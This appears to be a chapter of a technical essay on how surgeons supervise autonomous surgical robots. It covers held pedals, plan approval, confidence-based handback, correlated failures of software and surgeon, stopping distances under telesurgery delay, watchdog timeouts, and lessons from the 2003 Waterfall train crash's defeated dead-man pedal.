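STAR's operator gave permission once, by approving a plan on a screen. In *A comparison of assistive methods for suturing in MIRS* (minimally invasive robotic surgery), Fontanelli, Yang and Siciliano (2018) tested something closer to continuous permission on the research version of the da Vinci. The user touched the gripper to the tissue where the needle should enter and leave, and software calculated a circular path between the two points. In the supervised mode, the robot drove the needle along that path by itself while the user held down a pedal.

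Releasing the pedal stopped the automatic movement and returned the system to ordinary steering. To start another automatic movement, the user had to squeeze the hand grips in a set pattern with the pedal up, then press the pedal. This protects against accidental restarts better than requiring only a new press, because if a surgeon stamps on the pedal in surprise, the robot still follows their hands instead of driving the needle again.

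Ten people with some da Vinci experience tried the supervised mode, ordinary steering and two modes in which they shared control of the needle. The assisted modes roughly halved the time and the sideways force on the tissue. The supervised mode was the most precise and required the least work, but it succeeded less than 75% of the time. It failed when the needle sat wrongly in the gripper, when the user had picked a bad stitch, or when the tip did not emerge on the far side. The shared modes succeeded more often because the user could correct the needle's path during the stitch, whereas with a pedal alone the user could only stop it.

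The two kinds of permission would catch different problems in the row of 20 bowel stitches:

| Problem | Plan approval | Held pedal |
|---|---|---|
| A stitch is planned in the wrong place | Yes, if the screen shows it clearly | Only once the needle is visibly heading there |
| Tissue moves after approval | Only with a rule like STAR's 3 mm limit | Yes, if the surgeon notices in time |
| The needle twists in the gripper | No | Yes, if the surgeon notices in time |
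| The surgeon leaves the console | No | Yes |

The two gates also take up the surgeon's time differently. If each of four approvals takes a minute, plan approval takes four minutes in total, and the surgeon can think about each plan while nothing is moving. With the pedal, the surgeon holds and watches for ten minutes and has at most a second or two to react to any one problem. The table of states requires both gates before the robot can run because plan approval is the better place to catch a poor choice of stitch, and only the pedal can interrupt a good choice that is going wrong.

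Users' preferences support the same conclusion. In Fontanelli and colleagues' study, 60% of participants preferred a shared mode in which they advanced the needle by turning a hand control. Only 20% preferred the supervised mode, although it was the least tiring. More than half felt they had less control in the supervised mode, but none minded, partly because they could easily switch back to steering.

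### From the robot's hands to the surgeon's

Handback is the transfer of control from the robot to the surgeon during a subtask. It begins with a warning if there is time. If the score falls from 0.99 to a threshold of 0.95 at 0.01 per second, the system can alert the surgeon up to four seconds before the robot stops. If the gripper drops the needle, the score may fall below the threshold at once, leaving no time for a warning. The rest of the handback therefore has to work even when the surgeon isn't expecting it.

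Next, the robot enters its safe state and stays there. It should not give up control until the surgeon has taken it, because a limp arm with a needle in the bowel is worse than a stationary one. A time limit on the surgeon's response would be risky for the same reason, unless the robot keeps holding its position when the time runs out.

The angle of the surgeon's hand controls then has to match the tool's. In Fontanelli and colleagues' supervised mode, the controls stayed still while the needle swung through its arc, so the controls and the tool ended up pointing in quite different directions. If the software then connected them and made the tool copy the controls' angle, the needle would jump. With the needle's tip 15 mm from the gripper, a 20° mismatch would swing the tip about 5 mm inside the tissue.

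The difference in position is easy to handle because the software can pass on only how far the hand moves. For the angle, motors in the hand controls can turn the handles until they line up with the tool, or the software can wait until the surgeon has turned them to within a few degrees of the tool's angle. The software should also keep the jaws closed until the surgeon squeezes the handles to match, because a surgeon who takes hold with open fingers would otherwise open the jaws and drop the needle.

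While this is happening, the screen should show why the robot stopped. A message like "Needle not visible in gripper" is more useful than "Low confidence" because it directs the surgeon where to look, and a marker on the image is quicker still. If the robot stopped only because an ensemble's models disagree, the system may not be able to give a more specific reason, but it can show each model's proposed movement as an arrow so the surgeon can see how they differ.

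The surgeon may need to take over only briefly. In *STITCH* (Hari, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a da Vinci research robot sewing a phantom wound could ask a supervising surgeon for help up to twice per trial. The surgeon made a single corrective movement and immediately gave control back. With this help, the average number of stitches in a row rose from 2.9 to 4.5, and the robot closed the whole wound in 20% of trials, compared with none of 15 trials without help. The average time per stitch also fell, from 159 to 142 seconds, perhaps because the robot otherwise spends time retrying, up to five times, when it fails to pull the needle out or pass it between grippers.

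An immediate return suits a phantom that stays where it is. On living bowel the robot should measure the tissue again first.

Returning control to the robot can fail too. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 849 demonstrations with hand-held instruments, then had it remove the appendix from live rabbits. Before each handover, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' positions with the range in the demonstrations. All six were in range for the first rabbit and four of six for the next two, and the robot completed all three operations. In the fourth, the left arm's joints started in an awkward configuration, and a controller that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the learned software could move it. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived. An instrument can evidently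 be in a reasonable position while the arm holding it has no room to move, so the check before a handover should cover the arm's joints as well as the instrument's position.

### A patented confidence handover

*Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022; patent US 11,389,248) describes a complete scheme for handing control to the surgeon when confidence falls below a threshold. Software trained on records of earlier operations picks the next step and gives it a confidence score. In one example, the score is 94% and the threshold is 97%, so the robot does not perform the step and prompts the surgeon by sound, light or vibration. The surgeon acknowledges the prompt by taking control. This is a good choice because people can dismiss a message without reading it, while taking control at least puts their hands on the controls. The surgeon can also override the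 score and let the robot perform the step.

As Roh and colleagues describe it, the software scores how likely the proposed action is to be the one this surgeon would take next, based on a profile of the surgeon's past work. This is different from the chance of a good stitch. The software could give a high score to an action that copies the surgeon's bad habit, or to the right step that is then carried out badly, such as placing a screw at the wrong angle. An assessor would have to check the score against outcomes before treating 97% as a safety figure.

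Above the threshold, the robot announces its next action by speech, text or animation, and the surgeon can delay it or take over. The surgeon can veto the action but does not have to approve it, so the robot proceeds even if the surgeon has turned away to speak to a nurse. Similarly, after the surgeon completes the difficult step by hand, the first claim has the robot perform the following steps autonomously without requiring a fresh command. Adding a held pedal would close both gaps.

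Two variants conflict with the stop rule more directly. In one, the surgeon's controls stay disabled during autonomous work and become active only when the surgeon asks for control and the robot can safely stop its current step. A short delay while the handles line up is reasonable, but the stop shouldn't have to wait for the software's assessment, since the surgeon may be intervening because that assessment is wrong. In the other variant, the robot monitors the surgeon's steering and, if it detects "adverse physician input", completes the step automatically. The software would then start a movement against the surgeon's wishes. The robot could instead block a dangerous hand movement and hold still, which would protect the patient without taking over.

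Roh and colleagues also propose retraining the software until surgeons intervene less often, with perhaps 95% or more of planned steps running autonomously. The intervention rate could fall because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because surgeons have stopped noticing them, so it is a poor target without a separate count of bad steps. The patent describes a design and reports no trials.

### Correcting the robot in words

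A surgeon who only wants the gripper 2 mm further left has little reason to go through a full handback. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gallbladder-removal system from Johns Hopkins built around instructions in ordinary language. One neural network watches the operation and chooses an instruction, and a second turns that instruction into movement. According to the project page, the first network produces a task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines whether the second network receives the task or the correction.

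To teach recovery, the team deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them. These recordings were part of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In the tests, the first network redirected a clip applier that was about to close on both tubes instead of one, and corrected other attempts that had overshot or missed.

Like a confidence gate, the flag changes what happens when something looks wrong, but the robot keeps moving. That works for a missed grasp in open space. If the tool is about to clip the wrong tube, pausing for the surgeon would be safer, because the network that issues the correction may also have misidentified the tubes.

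Because the corrections are in words, a person could also give them, and the project page presents spoken feedback as a simple way for a surgeon to step in. Nobody intervened in the eight successful operations, so they provide no evidence of how well this works. The team later released its demonstrations, including the recoveries, as a public dataset called *ImitateCholec*, so other groups can train on corrections too.

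Spoken corrections can also do harm. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) tested brief human corrections on robots doing household tasks, such as "forward a little, down a little" for a fifth of a second while putting a mug in a microwave. It measured the benefit as failures recovered minus successes spoiled, which is the right measure for surgery too. But in those tests, the person watched a failed attempt before the robot tried again with the correction. A surgeon has to judge the direction, size and timing of a correction while the needle is moving, and may not get another attempt.

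Commands can also be ambiguous. "Left" might mean the surgeon's left, the patient's or the screen's. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a system that combines the camera picture with a list of what each tool can do, and uses conformal prediction to flag commands that remain ambiguous. The system resolved 60% of deliberately ambiguous requests drawn from gallbladder operations. For the rest, the robot should ask what the surgeon meant and stay still until it gets an answer.

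Speech can follow the stop and start rule if the designer handles each kind of command differently. Anybody in the room should be able to stop the robot by saying "stop", but speech can't replace the pedal because the room may be noisy. No spoken word should start the robot, because the microphone may pick up a remark meant for somebody else. A small spoken correction can take effect while the pedal is down if it stays within the approved tolerance, but a larger one should pause the robot and produce a new plan.

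Later systems still need this kind of guidance. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiments, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached, because the stage-recognition software agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time. The software that chooses the next task worked without help on eight excised gallbladders, but it may be the first part to need a person's help in a living animal.

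### When both gates miss the same stitch

It is natural to multiply the protection that two gates provide. If the confidence gate misses one bad stitch in ten and the surgeon misses one in five, the two together should miss one in 50. This is correct only if they fail independently, meaning that a stitch which fools the software is no more likely than any other to fool the surgeon. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the gate misses × chance that the surgeon misses what the gate missed

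In the earlier example of 1,000 stitches, 50 were bad and the gate missed five. Suppose a surgeon watching without any gate would notice 40 of the 50, or 80%, and with the gate would correct every bad stitch it flags.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bad stitches the surgeon would notice unaided | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Bad stitches the gate misses | 5 | 5 |
| Of those five, the surgeon notices | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |
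| Bad stitches left | 1 | 4 |

The surgeon and the gate, measured separately, each perform as well in one column as in the other, but in the second column they tend to fail on the same stitches. If bad stitches are spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a join of 20 stitches is about 2% in the first column and 7.7% in the second. The chance with the gate alone was 9.5%, so the surgeon's watching adds very little in the second case.

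The surgeon and the software are likely to make the same mistakes because they often look at the same picture. A person, like a neural network, can mistake a blood spot for the ink dot or miss that a stitch has caught only one layer. A steady confidence score of 0.98 on the screen can also make the surgeon less watchful.

The same problem occurs in the hardware. If one computer reads the pedal, calculates the score and commands the motors, and it crashes with the last command still running, neither gate can stop the motors. The pedal should therefore be able to stop them through a circuit that bypasses that computer.

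Adding more checks helps only if they draw on different information. Yee and colleagues' electrosurgical tool could fire only when five conditions were met: the software's request exceeded a threshold, the request occurred twice in succession, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. The first two conditions both depend on the learned software, so it will pass both if it mistakes the bowel for the appendix with high confidence. The jaw condition prevents the tool from firing with the jaw open, regardless of the software's output, but only the operator can notice that the jaw has closed on the wrong organ.

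For bowel stitches, a sensor that detects two layers in the jaw would help more than a second camera-based score. A view from another angle, or a force reading that the score doesn't use, can also make the surgeon more independent of the software. To find out whether this works, an assessor needs the surgeon's success rate on the stitches that the gate missed, because an overall rate of 80% is compatible with either column of the table.

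## Counting the delay between a fault and a stopped robot

When the confidence gate misses a fault, the surgeon has to notice it and lift a foot off the pedal, and the needle keeps moving until the robot stops. A designer can add up the delays between the fault and standstill to estimate the stopping distance, then work out how fast the robot may move. The total delay is longer when the surgeon is in another city, because the video and the pedal signal must both cross a network.

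### Adding up the delays

The camera has to capture the fault and the screen has to show it. The surgeon notices it, decides to stop the robot and lifts a foot. The pedal signal then reaches the robot's controller, which applies the brakes. The times in this table are illustrative and assume a needle moving at 5 mm/s.

| Part of the delay | Time | Needle travel |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the screen | 0.10 s | 0.5 mm |
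| Surgeon notices and decides | 0.70 s | 3.5 mm |
| Foot lifts | 0.20 s | 1.0 mm |
| Signal reaches the controller, which responds | 0.10 s | 0.5 mm |
| Robot brakes | 0.10 s | 0.25 mm |

Until the brakes act, the needle moves at its full speed v for a total time T, which here is 1.10 s. If it then slows at a steady rate a, braking takes v ÷ a seconds at an average speed of half v. Adding the two distances gives:

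stopping distance = vT + v²/(2a)

With a at 50 mm/s², the robot travels 5.5 + 0.25, or about 5.8 mm, before it stops, nearly twice the 3 mm gap between stitches. The surgeon's 0.9 seconds account for 4.5 mm of that distance. Brakes twice as strong would shorten it by only about 0.1 mm.

Suppose the network delays the picture by 0.2 s and the pedal signal by another 0.2 s. Both delays add to T, because the surgeon reacts to an old picture and the robot receives the reaction late. T rises to 1.5 s and the stopping distance to about 7.8 mm.

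If a blood vessel lies just over 2 mm beyond the planned path, the needle has to stop within 2 mm. Solving the formula for speed, with d as the permitted distance, gives:

v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

The needle may then move at about 1.8 mm/s when the surgeon is in the room and 1.3 mm/s when the surgeon is in the other city. The formula assumes the tissue stays still, so the designer should first subtract from d the distance breathing could move the vessel towards the needle.

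### Replacing the assumed times with measured ones

*Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices* (Pfister, Lue and colleagues, 2014) timed 47 medical students and eye surgeons. Each looked into a microscope, held down a switch and released it when a green light came on. They took 329 milliseconds on average to release it with a foot, about 10 milliseconds longer than with a hand. In a separate test, a pedal from an eye-surgery machine took about 64 milliseconds to spring back up after release.

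These figures are close to the best a person can do. The participants were waiting for a green light, which is much easier to see than a stitch going in 1 mm too shallow. They knew the light would come within 15 seconds and had no judgment to make, and the software discarded any response that took longer than half a second.

Drivers offer a more realistic comparison because they must recognise a hazard they weren't told to expect. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* puts their average time from perceiving a hazard to starting to brake or steer at 1.25 to 1.5 seconds, and notes that road designers commonly assume 2.5 seconds to cover slower drivers and surprises. A surgeon only has to lift a foot, not move it across to a brake, but still needs time to decide. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* combines several studies and gives an average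 of 0.45 seconds for choosing a response once the driver has recognised the danger. If surgeons are similar, the 0.70 seconds in the first table leaves only 0.25 seconds for noticing the fault.

Keeping the other illustrative times the same, these human times give very different stopping distances at 5 mm/s:

| Time from the fault's appearance on screen to the pedal's release | Stopping distance |
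|---|---|
| 0.39 s (medical staff waiting for a light, plus the pedal's return) | 3.2 mm |
| 0.90 s (illustrative) | 5.8 mm |
| 1.25 to 1.5 s (average driver) | 7.5 to 8.8 mm |
| 2.5 s (road design) | 13.8 mm |

An alert from the robot helps the surgeon notice a fault sooner, but response times still vary widely. *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that test drivers took control an average of 0.83 or 0.84 seconds after a system-failure alert, depending on the company. At one company the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average, so some drivers must have taken much longer. Designers should therefore calculate the delay using a slow response time, such as one that 95% of surgeons beat on that robot. A distracted surgeon will take even longer.

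People sometimes delay stepping in on purpose. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) measured when people intervened as a robot failed to navigate a map. The timing depended on the type of failure and the person's experience. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stalled near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. An experienced surgeon might likewise give a familiar robot another second to straighten its needle, and a needle moving at 5 mm/s would travel another 5 mm in that time.

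How quickly a person must stop a robot depends on the work. An undersea robot operator interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* considered two to three seconds about right for pressing an emergency stop. In that time, a needle moving at 5 mm/s would travel 10 to 15 mm, which is at least the full length of its 10 mm path through the tissue.

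Engineers can measure the machine's share more precisely. *ARTS* (2026), which describes an open-source three-arm robot for research on surgical autonomy, reports stopping distances of 0.72 mm at 10 mm/s and 7.76 mm at 100 mm/s. Both figures fit a delay of about 71 milliseconds followed by braking at roughly 8,000 mm/s². At 5 mm/s, the arm would stop in about 0.4 mm, about half the 0.75 mm allotted to the controller and brakes in the first table.

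Other machines are slower to respond. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a surgeon steered instruments in a live pig, and all 101 presses and releases of the pedal took effect within 0.2 seconds. If a robot took the full 0.2 seconds to respond, the illustrative stopping distance would grow by 0.5 mm. The instruments also lagged behind the surgeon's hand by 230 milliseconds. When the researchers corrected for this lag, the median error at the right-hand instrument's tip fell from 1.28 mm to 0.28 mm, so the lag caused most of the error.

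### Permission that expires

A pedal in the operating room can stop the robot by opening a circuit, but a pedal in another city can only send messages, which may not arrive. Suppose the console sends "start" when the surgeon presses the pedal and "stop" when the surgeon releases it. If the connection fails while the pedal is down, the robot never receives "stop" and keeps sewing.

To prevent this, each permission should expire. The console could read the pedal 100 times a second and send a new message each time the pedal is down. Each fresh message restarts a timer on the robot, called a watchdog. If the timer runs out, the robot enters the safe state that the designer chose for that tool. The robot therefore responds the same way whether the surgeon lifts their foot, the console crashes or a cable breaks.

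The watchdog also has to check how old each message is. A congested network can delay messages and still deliver them at regular intervals, so a watchdog that checked only whether messages kept arriving could let the robot run on a pedal message sent two seconds earlier. To prevent this, the robot can number its camera images, and the console can return the number of the image on screen with every pedal message. The robot then looks up when it took that image. This also detects a frozen screen, which is dangerous because a surgeon looking at a still image of a good stitch has no reason to release the pedal.

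The designer then has to choose the watchdog's timeout. If the connection fails just as the surgeon lifts a foot, the distance a needle at 5 mm/s travels before the watchdog reacts is 0.25 mm with a 50-millisecond timeout, 1 mm with 200 milliseconds and 5 mm with a full second. But a short timeout causes false stops, because the delay varies from one message to the next (jitter).

*Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes six operations in which a surgeon at a console in Wuhan steered a robot that removed part of a patient's liver in Guiyang, about 1,200 km away. Jitter was below 1 millisecond most of the time but reached 128.5 milliseconds in the sixth operation. A disconnected network cable also interrupted that operation for about three minutes. On an autonomous robot, a 50-millisecond timeout would probably have caused a false stop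 at the jitter's peak, while a 200-millisecond timeout would probably have tolerated it. Either would have stopped the robot promptly when the cable was disconnected.

The number of false stops depends on how often the connection has long gaps. If it has a gap of more than 50 milliseconds once a minute, a 50-millisecond timeout interrupts a ten-minute row of stitches ten times, perhaps with the needle halfway through the bowel wall. If it has a gap of more than 200 milliseconds once an hour, a 200-millisecond timeout interrupts about one row in six. The robot could also respond in two stages, for example by slowing from 5 to 1 mm/s after 50 milliseconds without a message and stopping after 200. Ignoring braking, the needle would then travel 0.4 mm after the last message, instead of the 1 mm it would travel if it kept its full speed until the stop.

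When the connection returns, the robot should discard any pedal messages that the network stored during the gap, although stored commands can be useful when a surgeon is steering. Wang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication*, tested stored steering commands with eight engineering students who moved pegs on a board with a da Vinci research robot. The connection repeatedly worked for about 3.2 seconds and then failed for about 0.8. In one condition, the robot and the hand controls locked during each failure. In the other, the students kept working with a simulated instrument drawn over the frozen picture, and the real instrument repeated their movements at double speed when the connection returned. Replaying the movements cut the average task time by 23%.

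Replaying stored commands is meant for short connection failures and scenes that barely move. A stored pedal press records only that the surgeon accepted an image that is now out of date, not where the instrument should go, as a steering command does. Replaying 0.8 seconds of presses would let the needle travel 4 mm without anyone's approval for the current scene. If permission expired instead, the same connection would stop the robot seven or eight times in a 30-second stitch. Someone other than the remote surgeon should hold the pedal when the connection is that bad.

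### Confidence scores that are out of date

Delay affects the confidence gate too, because a score describes the tissue as it was when the camera took the picture. Even a score that was accurate when the software computed it may be out of date. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, imitated a moving operating field with a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 cm. If the platform swung smoothly 10 mm to either side, its top speed was about 12.6 mm/s. Tissue moving that way could be 1.3 mm from where a 0.1-second-old picture showed it. With a 0.3-second-old picture, the error could be 3.7 mm, which is more than the gap between stitches.

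The robot should therefore record when the image behind each score was taken, and the gate should treat a score that is too old as a low score. A reasonable age limit is the distance the tissue may safely move divided by the tissue's top speed. With a tolerance of 1 mm, the limit is 0.08 seconds for tissue moving at 12.6 mm/s and 0.5 seconds for tissue drifting at 2 mm/s.

A score can be too old even without a network. The suturing software of Empleo and colleagues replans every four timesteps, so at ten timesteps a second its uncertainty estimate could be up to 0.4 seconds old. Sending images to a distant computer for scoring would add a network round trip, so the scoring software should run beside the patient. The assessor should also check calibration with the real delay in place, because a score that matches the success rate on a bench, where the result comes back almost instantly, may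 be too optimistic when the tissue has time to move.

### Experiments with delayed steering

Research on delay in surgery has focused on steering. In the moving-platform study, 34 people, from medical students to surgeons experienced with robots, did four tasks with delays of up to 300 milliseconds. The hardest task, passing rings from one hand to the other, took 40.7 seconds with no delay, 51.2 seconds at 100 milliseconds and 58.7 seconds at 150. Faults, such as dropped rings, rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Nankaku and colleagues suggest that participants may have limited their faults by taking longer and moving the instruments more, and conclude that a delay of 100 milliseconds or less may be acceptable. Everyone did the tasks in order of increasing delay, so practice may have hidden part of the harm.

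A supervising surgeon can't protect the patient by working more slowly, because the robot sets the pace. It keeps the same speed when the delay doubles unless somebody has programmed it to slow down. The surgeon may not notice the longer delay, because holding down a pedal gives them no hand movement to compare with the picture, whereas a surgeon steering the instrument would see it lag behind their hand.

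Tests on stationary targets have produced higher limits. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a simulator study in which 16 medical students cut tissue and drove needles with delays of up to a second, then rated the difficulty. They found delays under 200 milliseconds ideal, 400 to 500 possibly acceptable, and 800 to 1,000 quite difficult. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* reports that a delay of 107 to 132 milliseconds between Japan and Singapore did not affect how long surgeons took to suture in a training box. Targets in a training box don't move with breathing, which may explain why Nankaku and colleagues, who used a moving target, found worse performance at similar delays. Tests on moving targets are the better guide for a supervising surgeon, who has to watch for tissue movement.

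Smaller movements can reduce the errors that delay causes. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, asked ten people without surgical experience to click on targets with a mouse. The software delayed the pointer by 0, 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds and reduced its movement to as little as a tenth of the hand's. At every delay above zero, reducing the movement to 40% or less produced smaller errors. People became slower at the strongest reductions, except at 750 milliseconds, where overshooting the target may have added as much time as the smaller movements did. The best reduction generally became stronger as the delay grew, but differed from person to person. Clicking on targets is very different from sewing bowel, but the result supports making an autonomous robot slower as its connection gets worse.

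There is no agreed limit even for steering. In the studies that Lim and colleagues review, difficulties first appear at delays of anywhere from 50 to 270 milliseconds. In the letter *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) call delays below 200 milliseconds ideal and 200 to 320 potentially manageable, and warn that claims for telesurgery go beyond the evidence. None of these limits can simply be applied to a held pedal, because a 300-millisecond delay adds 1.5 mm to the stopping distance at 5 mm/s even if surgeons can steer with it.

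### Delays in operations on patients

Surgeons now operate remotely on patients over good connections with short delays. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared remote and local robotic operations on the prostate and kidney in China in 2023 and 2024. All 32 patients who had remote surgery met the trial's definition of success, as did 30 of the 31 who had local surgery. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on another 18 patients. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) describes five patients in Kuwait whose surgeon was about 7,000 km away in Shanghai.

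One round trip covers both the journey of the picture and that of the pedal signal, so it translates directly into extra needle travel:

| Operations | Patients | Round-trip network delay | Extra travel at 5 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, prostate and kidney | 32 | Averages of 20 to 48 ms by route | 0.1 to 0.2 mm |
| Tai and colleagues, prostate and kidney | 18 | Average of 38 ms | 0.2 mm |
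| Liao and colleagues, liver | 6 | 16 to 130 ms | 0.1 to 0.6 mm |
| Aldousari and colleagues, prostate and kidney | 5 | Average of 167 ms, peak of 304 ms | 0.8 mm, peak of 1.5 mm |

Some connections are faster still. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* reports a delay of no more than 12 milliseconds in two lung operations in Brazil. The delay averaged 12 milliseconds in the five operations in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, one of which the team switched from remote control. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes an October operation by a doctor in Florida.

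On most of these connections, the network would add far less to the stopping distance than the 4.5 mm the surgeon adds. The illustrative delay of 0.4 seconds is longer than any in the table and closer to that of a satellite link. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) cites a satellite delay of 561 milliseconds between London and Toronto. With that delay, the illustrative stopping distance would be about 8.6 mm.

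An assessor should ask what a reported delay includes. Tai and colleagues also measured 20 milliseconds for encoding and decoding the video and 21 for displaying it, which brings the total to about 80, twice the network figure. Distance is also a poor guide to delay. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, a review of earlier work, lists two groups of patients who were typically just under 200 km from their surgeon, with a total delay of 31.5 milliseconds for one group and 176 for the other.

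Surgeons steered the robot in all of these operations, and safety rules written for steering can be too slow for an autonomous robot. In Kuwait, the local surgeon was to take over if the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds for more than five minutes, long enough for a robot that takes 30 seconds per stitch to place ten stitches. Aldousari and colleagues report that delays above 300 milliseconds lasted only a second or two and that the surgeon did not notice them. If a surgeon were controlling an autonomous robot with a pedal, such a delay would increase the stopping distance without the surgeon noticing. Switching control between the two consoles took less than five seconds, but a needle left running could travel up to 25 mm in that time, so the robot would have to stop before the switch began.

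### Does local autonomy make delay tolerable?

Hulin, Panzirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, an overview from the German Aerospace Center, that the more a robot does for itself, the better its operator can cope with delay and a poor picture. The robot uses its own sensors and does not have to wait for each command. In the bowel example, it could follow the patient's breathing with almost no delay, while a surgeon steering from a distance would be reacting to tissue that had already moved.

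But the surgeon's stop signal has to cross the same network as before. An instrument that the surgeon is steering waits for the next command if the surgeon hesitates, but an autonomous needle keeps moving until the stop signal arrives, so it travels farther when the delay is longer. With 0.4 seconds of network delay, the needle covers 7.8 mm of its 10 mm path before it stops, and by then the surgeon has lost most of the chance to prevent the stitch.

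Delay also makes the robot harder to watch. Thompson and colleagues point out that a person who decides when to intervene has to monitor the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next. The longer the delay, the further ahead that person has to predict. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds, a surgeon has to recognise a mistake 1.5 seconds before the needle does harm.

Lim and colleagues have a different objection to autonomy as a remedy. A supervised robot needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and they consider surgery too unpredictable for that. Hulin and colleagues have a method that partly answers this objection by shifting authority from the robot to the human as sensor measurements get noisier. On a delayed connection, though, the surgeon would be taking over at the hardest moments with a late view of what is happening. The robot should therefore stop before the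 surgeon takes over.

How much autonomy helps depends on whether the software can detect the fault or only the surgeon can. Suppose the software beside the patient needs 0.1 seconds to compute a low score and the controller needs another 0.1 seconds to respond. The needle then travels 1.25 mm before stopping, however far away the surgeon is. Local autonomy therefore makes the delay tolerable when the software promptly detects a dropped needle. If the software mistakes a blood spot for the entry point, the score stays high, only the surgeon can stop the robot, and the distance is still 7.8 mm. An assessor should therefore calculate the stopping distance separately for faults that the score is known to miss. If that distance would cause harm, the remote pedal does not count as protection against those faults.

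### Shortening the distance

Everything that can stop the robot without the remote surgeon should be beside the patient: the watchdog, the confidence gate, any force limit and an ordinary stop button. Each should work without a response from the console. The remote surgeon can also stop the robot but should not be able to turn these protections off, because an out-of-date image may be making the surgeon think they are wrong.

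A second pedal at the bedside would let someone stop the robot without network delay. The staff to do this are often there already. The trial in China and the operations in Kuwait and Guiyang all had a spare console in the patient's operating room, and in Kuwait an experienced robotic surgeon stood ready to use it. If the robot moves only while both surgeons hold their pedals down, the bedside surgeon can stop the illustrative needle after 5.8 mm instead of 7.8 mm. That surgeon needs a good view of the stitch and no other job during it, because each surgeon may assume the other is watching. On a poor connection, it would be better for the remote surgeon to approve the plan and the bedside surgeon alone to hold the pedal.

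The robot can also adjust its speed to the delay it measures. To stay within 2 mm with the illustrative human times, the needle could move at about 1.6 mm/s at the average delay between Shanghai and Kuwait, and 1.4 mm/s at the peak. The software should use the worst delay of the last minute or so, because the average is lower than the peaks. Slowing down adds little time if the robot does it only inside the tissue. At 1.3 mm/s the 10 mm path takes about 7.6 seconds instead of two, which adds just under two minutes to a row of 20 stitches. But a slow needle spends longer in bowel that is moving around it, so the designer should set a minimum speed and have the robot wait outside the tissue when the delay is too long for that speed.

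Before an action that nobody can undo, such as cutting a duct, the robot should stop and wait for a fresh press. The console should accept the press only after showing a picture taken since the robot stopped, so that the surgeon judges the tool's actual position. The robot then recalculates its confidence score and checks that the tissue did not move beyond the tolerance while the press signal was in transit. Pausing for 1.5 seconds before each needle entry would add only 30 seconds to the row of stitches, and the surgeon could refuse a badly placed stitch while the needle was still outside the bowel.

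## When the surgeon holds the pedal but is not watching

A surgeon who is listening to the anaesthetist, or whose mind has wandered after 15 good stitches, can hold the pedal down as firmly as one who is watching the needle. Railways used held pedals long before surgical robots did, and investigators of a fatal train crash in Australia worked out how a pedal stayed down when nobody was in control.

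### The Waterfall crash

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned on a curve 2 km south of Waterfall station in New South Wales (NSW), killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The train had entered the curve at about 117 km/h, and the speed limit was 60 km/h. A Special Commission of Inquiry found that the driver had had a sudden cardiac arrest. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, a technical investigation released with the Commission's report, examined why the train kept going.

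The train had a dead-man system that cut the power and applied the brakes unless the driver held a foot pedal or a twisted handle in position. The driver was probably using the pedal. He weighed about 118 kg, and when he collapsed, the weight of his legs kept the pedal down. His last action was probably to apply full power, and the train accelerated for about another minute.

Investigators measured the pedal on the crashed train and on five others. Setting a pedal took between 84 and 96 N, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 N, roughly the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg. The design drawing gave a minimum force for setting the pedal, but nobody had specified one for keeping it set. Three police volunteers of the driver's build then posed as unconscious drivers in a simulator. Anyone over 110 kg could hold the pedal down by resting both feet towards the front of it. A person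 of the driver's weight could do it with their legs crossed and one foot on the pedal.

The railway had known about the problem since 1988, when an instructor wrote that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". Some drivers also deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging a signal-flag stick under the desk to hold it in the centre position. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled. Routine maintenance would not have revealed the weakness, because the engineer only pressed the pedal until a light came on and did not test whether permission ended when it should.

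The train's guard could also have applied the emergency brake, but he or she knew the driver to be careful and was probably very tired. The guard also had no training in recognising a runaway train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

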